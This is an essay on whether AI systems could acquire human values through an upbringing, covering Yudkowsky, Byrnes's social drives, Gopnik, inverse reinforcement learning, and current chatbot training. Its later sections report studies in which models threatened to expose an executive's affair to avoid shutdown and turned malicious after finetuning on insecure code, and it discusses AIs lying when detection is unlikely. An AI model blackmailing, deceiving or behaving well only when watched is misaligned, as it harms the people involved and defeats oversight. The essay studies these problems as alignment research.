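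Turing thought ordinary school would not suit a child machine because the other children would make too much fun of it. He taught a simple child machine a few things himself, but considered his method too unorthodox to call the experiment a success. He was writing about intelligence, and didn't ask whether such a machine would come to care about the same things as its teachers.

### Why the same upbringing might not work on a machine

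In *Detached Lever Fallacy* (2008), Yudkowsky argues against the hope that kind but occasionally strict parents could make an AI kind. He explains that people notice the effects of what parents say and do because these vary, but overlook the machinery in a child's brain on which an upbringing depends, because it is always there and is much the same in every child. Comparing one child with another therefore can't reveal what that machinery contributes, but comparing children with other animals can. People occasionally raise a wolf or a chimpanzee from birth in a loving family, and Byrnes notes that these stories often end with somebody losing a limb.

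Children also respond to their surroundings in ways other than copying them. When the adults around them speak a mixture of makeshift languages, children develop a creole, a full language with its own grammar, much as the children in Managua made a language out of gestures. People also tend to return kindness for kindness, though too much unconditional kindness can spoil a child. A machine without these responses could react to a loving childhood entirely differently, or not at all. Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and whose goal stays the same after loving parents raise it. When the economist Robin Hanson asked whether the environment that raised an AI would at least affect how the grown AI turned out, Yudkowsky said it would, but in whatever way its programmers had arranged.

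Adults use rewards and punishments to teach children, from about the age of one, to say "please" and not to hit. *Endogenous alignment* argues that this discipline, too, works because children have instincts that make them alignable.

Yudkowsky's account allows for the variety of human cultures even with so much built-in machinery, since the same machinery can respond differently to different upbringings. As an example of that variety, a commenter on *A case for AI alignment being difficult* observed that one species has produced both the Jains, who are known for non-violence, and the Mongols of Genghis Khan's time. Yudkowsky claims only that upbringing cannot produce some results, such as the selfless workers that the Soviet Union failed to create through years of indoctrination.

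Without the right machinery, a reward can also teach the wrong lesson. Alexander asked how a child learns "don't steal" instead of "don't get caught stealing", and *We need a field of Reward Function Design* raises the same problem for machines. A programmer can punish only the lies that someone detects, so a penalty for lying is the same as a penalty for getting caught lying. Suppose a machine gains 1 point from each lie and loses 10 points for each lie detected. If people detect one lie in five, the average penalty is 2 points per lie, and the machine does better by being honest. If the machine becomes so skilful that they detect only one in twenty, the average penalty falls to half a point, and a machine whose only goal is points will lie.

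### People with psychopathy, and models that imitate people

The machinery also differs between people, which gives Yudkowsky's argument a rough test. People with psychopathy can grow up in ordinary families and learn the same norms as their siblings, yet feel little guilt about breaking them. In *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes suggests that sociopaths, his word for roughly the same group, get little or no innate pleasure from other people's approval. He uses this to explain why the psychologist Martha Stout regards a habit of appealing for pity as a warning sign. Appealing for pity is an effective tactic, but most people are reluctant to use it because they care how they look to others, and someone who doesn't care lacks that reluctance.

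This suggests that a normal upbringing isn't enough, but it isn't a clean experiment, because parents may treat a child who shows no remorse differently from the start. Caring about approval may also be different from caring about people. One commenter on *Social drives 2* reported having almost no guilt or concern for others, but a very strong wish to be liked. Byrnes guessed that she had feelings she didn't notice. The commenter thought she had suppressed them over the years because they were exhausting. One self-report can't settle whether the two kinds of caring differ, but it is a reason to worry about plans to make a machine kind by making it want approval.

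Unlike the paperclip maximiser, language models don't begin with arbitrary goals. They learn to continue text written by people, most of whom have the usual drives, and so pick up many of the responses that those drives produce. Nobody had to write code to make a chatbot reply politely when someone thanks it. Byrnes accepts in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025) that language models behave to some extent as if they wanted approval. Pessimists reply that this behaviour is fake or brittle and will break down as models become more powerful. Byrnes says he can't tell who is right. He thinks that systems based on reinforcement learning will reach human-level intelligence and that language models won't. Those systems would not want approval unless programmers deliberately included that motive.

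Psychopathy illustrates a limit of imitation. Someone who feels no remorse can still write a moving apology. A model that learns to write such apologies has learned how remorse is expressed in text, which people can know without feeling remorse.

### Building the drives before the upbringing

Byrnes proposes that researchers first work out which innate drives lead people to care about one another, then build edited versions of those drives into an AI, and only then give it suitable experience. He contrasts this with controlled systems, in which the designers decide what the AI should try to do, such as design a better solar cell without disastrous side effects, and build it to do that. Designers who start from drives can't say exactly which goals the AI will develop, so their confidence has to come from understanding how the goals arise. Byrnes recommends research on both approaches, since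 they can be combined and either may turn out to be impossible. Social drives can produce decent behaviour in human beings, but nature contains no example of a controlled system.

*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) divides the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, starts from random settings and learns during life. The Steering Subsystem, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains circuits specified by the genome, including the innate drives. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* argues that AI researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but have hardly explored which signals a system should learn from. If so, AI research has copied the innate drives less than any other part of the brain.

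In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes defines an innate drive as a circuit, a reward as the signal that circuit causes, and a desire as a learned idea that seems good because a reward followed it. When a hungry mouse eats cheese, the reward is the signal that eating causes, not the cheese itself. Byrnes attributes four kinds of social reward to one circuit, but nobody has yet found the cells that would make it up.

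| | The other person is not thinking about the child | The other person is thinking about the child |
|---|---|---|
| A friend or idol | Sympathy: it feels good when they are happy | Approval: it feels good when they think well of the child |
| An enemy | Schadenfreude: it feels good when they suffer | Provocation: it feels good to pick a fight |

Thoughts as well as events can trigger these rewards. This is Byrnes's partial answer to Turner's doubts about how genes could act on learned concepts. The genome can specify a detector for a large spider in view, but not for the belief that there is one behind the sofa. However, the brain can learn to predict the detector's reaction from anything associated with spiders, and the prediction itself can trigger a real penalty. A child who has seen friends frown can likewise feel a faint version of their disapproval by imagining it, so on this account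 a few real reactions can keep influencing the child for years. Byrnes would not be surprised if people turned their attention to how they look to others 10,000 times a day. He considers this the source of pride and the reason people follow norms when nobody is watching.

Approval also affects whose norms a child picks up. Thirteen-year-olds copy seventeen-year-olds, whom they admire, and ignore forty-year-olds. A commenter objected that approval explains why people follow norms but not why they began to enforce them, since punishing a liar wins approval only if people already see it as a sign of honesty. Byrnes replied that enforcement could grow out of ordinary conflicts. If one sister wants pizza and the other wants sushi, each may get angry at the other for making her evening worse. People learn from such conflicts that others get angry at whoever does things they dislike, so getting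 angry at a liar becomes a way to show that one values honesty.

Byrnes would leave schadenfreude and provocation out of an AI. He would keep sympathy, but sympathy alone could lead a powerful machine to put everyone on a heroin drip because that would make them feel good. Approval should counteract this, since it leads people to respect what others want as well as how they feel.

### Learning by watching and by taking part

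Byrnes thinks that an AI with the right drives would probably turn out well in a loving family, but he doubts that a family is necessary. He believes that people learn more by watching others than by interacting with them, and cites the anthropologist David Lancy, who concluded that deliberate teaching is rare in most cultures. Requiring live conversation would also slow training. An AI that learned 1,000 times as fast as a person could get through 20 years of experience in about a week. If it also needed 5,000 hours of live conversation, the conversation alone would take 30 weeks, and developers who left it out would finish far sooner. They could shorten the delay by having many copies of the AI talk to different people at once and merging what the copies learned, or they could have the AI watch videos, which can run at any speed.

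Byrnes's later work gives interaction a larger role. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) suggests that videos could activate an AI's sympathy but not its drive for approval, which depends on people who are thinking about the AI. To activate that drive, the AI would have to talk to live people who judged what it did. A static corpus may therefore not be enough, even if it contains all the information about a norm, because the AI would lack the experience that would make it want to follow the norm. A simulated parent might also work, since Byrnes points out that people can be motivated by how they would appear to a cartoon character.

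An AI that wants approval may learn only to make a good impression. Byrnes expects it to learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest, because people's immediate reactions depend on the impression it makes. He hopes that a different motive could lead to real honesty. People often take pride in something they already enjoy. For example, a person who loves wine may come to admire other wine lovers and then see himself as a connoisseur. An AI that hated confusion and enjoyed understanding might similarly come to admire people who explain things clearly and truthfully, and take pride in doing so itself. Byrnes acknowledges that this mechanism is convoluted and might not survive in an AI much more powerful than any person.

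He also spent a long time on whether people follow norms only because they might get caught. If so, a machine that nobody could catch would have no motive to follow them. He has tentatively concluded that pride in one's own honesty can survive a great imbalance of power, though not automatically. Another danger is that the AI would sympathize with the wrong things. People can be indifferent to the suffering of slaves and worry about teddy bears, and a machine could make either mistake.

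The effects of a good childhood might not last, either. An AI that keeps learning will eventually leave the surroundings its designers chose, and Byrnes expects it to settle into whatever behaviour suits its drives and its new surroundings, as grown children do when they move to a distant city. He still thinks the early surroundings matter, because people from different cultures keep different ideas of a good life, and because an AI might make irreversible decisions before it has had time to change. In 2017, Jilk and colleagues proposed reverse-engineering human drives and then raising an AI in a family. One of them has since called this approach inadequate, partly because the drives are so hard to reverse-engineer.

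### Caregivers and communities

Gopnik starts with the adults who look after the child, while Byrnes starts with the child's drives. She contrasts care with the idea of a social contract, in which independent people each give something up and all end up better off. A father who looks after a helpless baby extends his own interests to include the baby's, and his task is to turn someone who can't yet make decisions into someone who can. Caregivers also protect children while the children experiment with new values. Gopnik mentions Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects*, in which people raise intelligent programs and have to work out when to tell them what to do and when to let them decide for themselves.

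Gopnik doesn't explain how to give a machine the ability to benefit from care, so Yudkowsky's objection applies to her proposal too. She does say that upbringing depends on sophisticated abilities in both the caregiver and the child, such as understanding what other people think. She would also leave an AI free to reject the values it inherits, because she considers that freedom part of a good upbringing. Many developers would prefer to remove it, and an AI might be easier to raise than a child if its designers left out the drives that lead toddlers to go through a stage of refusing everything.

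Care also has an advantage over a contract if machines become much more powerful than people, because the stronger party to a contract has little reason to protect a weaker one that can offer nothing in return. But machines would then have to care for people, and Gopnik writes mainly about people caring for machines. *Alignment is social* gives another reason to look beyond a single family. It criticises methods that fit a model to individual preferences, and argues that the basic alignment problem of human societies is getting self-interested people to act in ways that are good for others.

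Oliveira and colleagues proposed in 2023 that an AI should learn the values of the community it operates in, as a child does. Their method is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from people's behaviour the reward that would explain it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a player in a game can give up 1 point to give another player 3. Let w be the value the player places on the other's points relative to their own, and P the probability that the player helps. A simple model is

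ln(P / (1 − P)) = −1 + 3w.

If members of one community help 73 per cent of the time, the left side is 1 and w is 2/3. If members of another help 27 per cent of the time, the left side is −1 and w is 0. An AI can apply these values to a situation it has never observed. When helping costs 2 points and provides 4, the right side becomes −2 + 4w, so an AI with the first community's values would help 66 per cent of the time and one with the second's 12 per cent.

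In the experiment by Oliveira and colleagues, AI agents observed how members of different cultural groups behaved in an online virtual world. An agent that learned from the average behaviour of one group acquired that group's level of altruism, and the altruism carried over to new situations. The method avoids Yudkowsky's objection because the designers give the AI the reward inferred from the group's behaviour, so it doesn't need to react to an upbringing as a child would.

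But several reward functions can explain the same behaviour. People may help because they care about the other player, expect a favour in return, or want to look generous. An AI that inferred the wrong reason would behave differently from them when nobody was watching. Averaging over a group also hides the norms of particular families, such as what a child may tease a cousin about.

### What children inherit and what they learn

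How much designers have to build into the machine depends on how much children inherit. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes holds that imitation, mindreading (working out what other people think and want) and much of morality are products of culture. On her account, children inherit powerful general-purpose learning and a tendency to attend to faces and voices, and they learn the more specialised abilities from other people. The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that children have innate learning biases, which make them readier to learn some things than others.

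Several earlier findings bear on this dispute without settling it. Deaf adults with no language apparently don't learn that people can hold false beliefs by watching others, as Heyes would expect if mindreading depends on conversation. Deaf children in the United States and China invented similar gestures, which looks more like the result of a shared bias. The infants who learned Mandarin sounds from people but not from DVDs fit either view. They may have been born preferring to learn from people, or have learned in nine months that people are worth listening to.

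If Heyes is right, a child gets much of the hidden machinery Yudkowsky describes from upbringing. An AI with strong general learning and a few preferences about what to pay attention to might then learn the rest from people, or from records of them. If Carruthers is right, designers have to build in the biases or provide more examples instead, and examples are hard to provide for norms that nobody thinks to write down.

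Byrnes agrees with part of each view. He thinks the cortex learns its concepts during life and doubts that the genome contains a ready-made module for each one, but he considers the basic social motives innate. He and Heyes could both be right, since someone who has learned to work out what others feel can use that skill to comfort or exploit them.

Byrnes argues in *Social drives 1* that a learned desire lasts only as long as it continues to predict reward. Children might learn to be kind without a separate drive for kindness, because kind people tend to get help and company in return. But a child who is kind only for those benefits should stop being kind when they end. Many adults stay kind anyway, which suggests that kindness is rewarding in itself or that imagining their friends' approval is enough to sustain it.

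### What current training already provides

Developers of chatbots already use several of the methods that Turing considered. They first train a model on a fixed collection of human text, which includes many descriptions of how people treat one another. People then compare the model's answers, and the developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, like the ones Liu and colleagues trained on parents' reactions, which they use to adjust the chatbot. Another model can make some of the comparisons in place of people.

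Developers also write down principles, and *AI alignment as a policy problem* describes two examples. The AI company Anthropic uses a written constitution to guide its models' behaviour, and OpenAI's Model Spec sets out rules and a hierarchy of instructions. The essay points out that these documents contain judgements about values and authority, and that private companies make most of these judgements.

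Turing's limit on rewards also applies to comparisons between answers. Choosing the better of two answers provides at most 1 bit, so 50,000 comparisons provide at most 50,000 bits. At 5 bits a word, a 10,000-word document contains about as much information, and it can state a general rule directly. The model can use the document only because it has already learned from other text what the words mean.

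Of these sources, only the feedback depends on what the model itself has done, and it is much more limited than the reactions a child gets. A cousin whose feelings are hurt may sulk, complain to an aunt and still remember the remark the next summer, while a rater only records which of two answers they prefer. Users also react to a chatbot's jokes, and the model can adjust during the conversation. But its weights normally stay the same, so it learns nothing lasting from those reactions unless developers later use them for training.

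Values learned in training can affect a model's behavior far beyond the training examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained the language model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. Afterwards it sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as that AIs should enslave humans. This did not happen when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was insecure in both conditions, so the model seems to have learned something from the apparent intentions behind it.

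That resembles how people judge conduct, and it gives some hope that good examples could also have broad effects. It also means that a narrow set of bad examples can partly undo values that a model seemed to have acquired. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* describes it as somewhat reassuring that current models already handle unfamiliar situations well, even if a complicated mix of strange motives drives them. But it acknowledges that people will find it harder to predict how such motives apply in a new case than how human motives would.

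### Knowing a norm and being moved by it

A chatbot can describe a norm correctly without any tendency to follow it. In the discussion of *A case for AI alignment being difficult*, a commenter suggested collecting many human preferences and training a model to predict people's judgements. The essay's author replied that what people would say about their values differs from what they want as agents. People would also have reason not to hand the future to an AI that only tried to win their approval.

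Turing proposed a child machine with an explicit link between knowing and doing. If the teacher said "Do your homework now", and the machine had accepted that everything the teacher said was true, it would conclude that it should do its homework and, by design, automatically start. A model trained only to predict text has no such link. Training it on text that says lying is wrong makes it more likely to write that lying is wrong, but it can write this while lying.

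Feedback connects norms to behaviour, but it may produce the wrong motive. In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes imagines someone secretly pressing a reward button whenever a robot follows a rule. He expects the robot to end up wanting to be noticed following rules, whereas a person might take pride in following them. Both motives lead to the same behaviour while someone is watching.

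In 2025, Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic tested what 16 language models do when a norm conflicts with a goal. They gave the models access to email in invented companies. In one scenario, the model discovered that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Models from several developers threatened to expose the affair, and some had acknowledged in their written reasoning that this was unethical. A model can therefore recognise a norm, apply it correctly to its own situation and still break it. Explicit instructions against such behaviour made blackmail rarer but did not eliminate it. The researchers had designed the scenarios to leave few other options, and some models may have suspected a test, so the results can't show how often models would resort to blackmail in practice.

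People also give in to temptation, and someone who does so once may still care about the norm. Measuring how much a model will give up to follow the norm would be more informative. Researchers could offer a model larger and larger gains for breaking a norm, as in the game where helping means losing points, and record when it gives in. They could then repeat the test with the model believing that nobody would find out. If it gave in for a much smaller gain, its earlier compliance would have depended mostly on the chance of getting caught.
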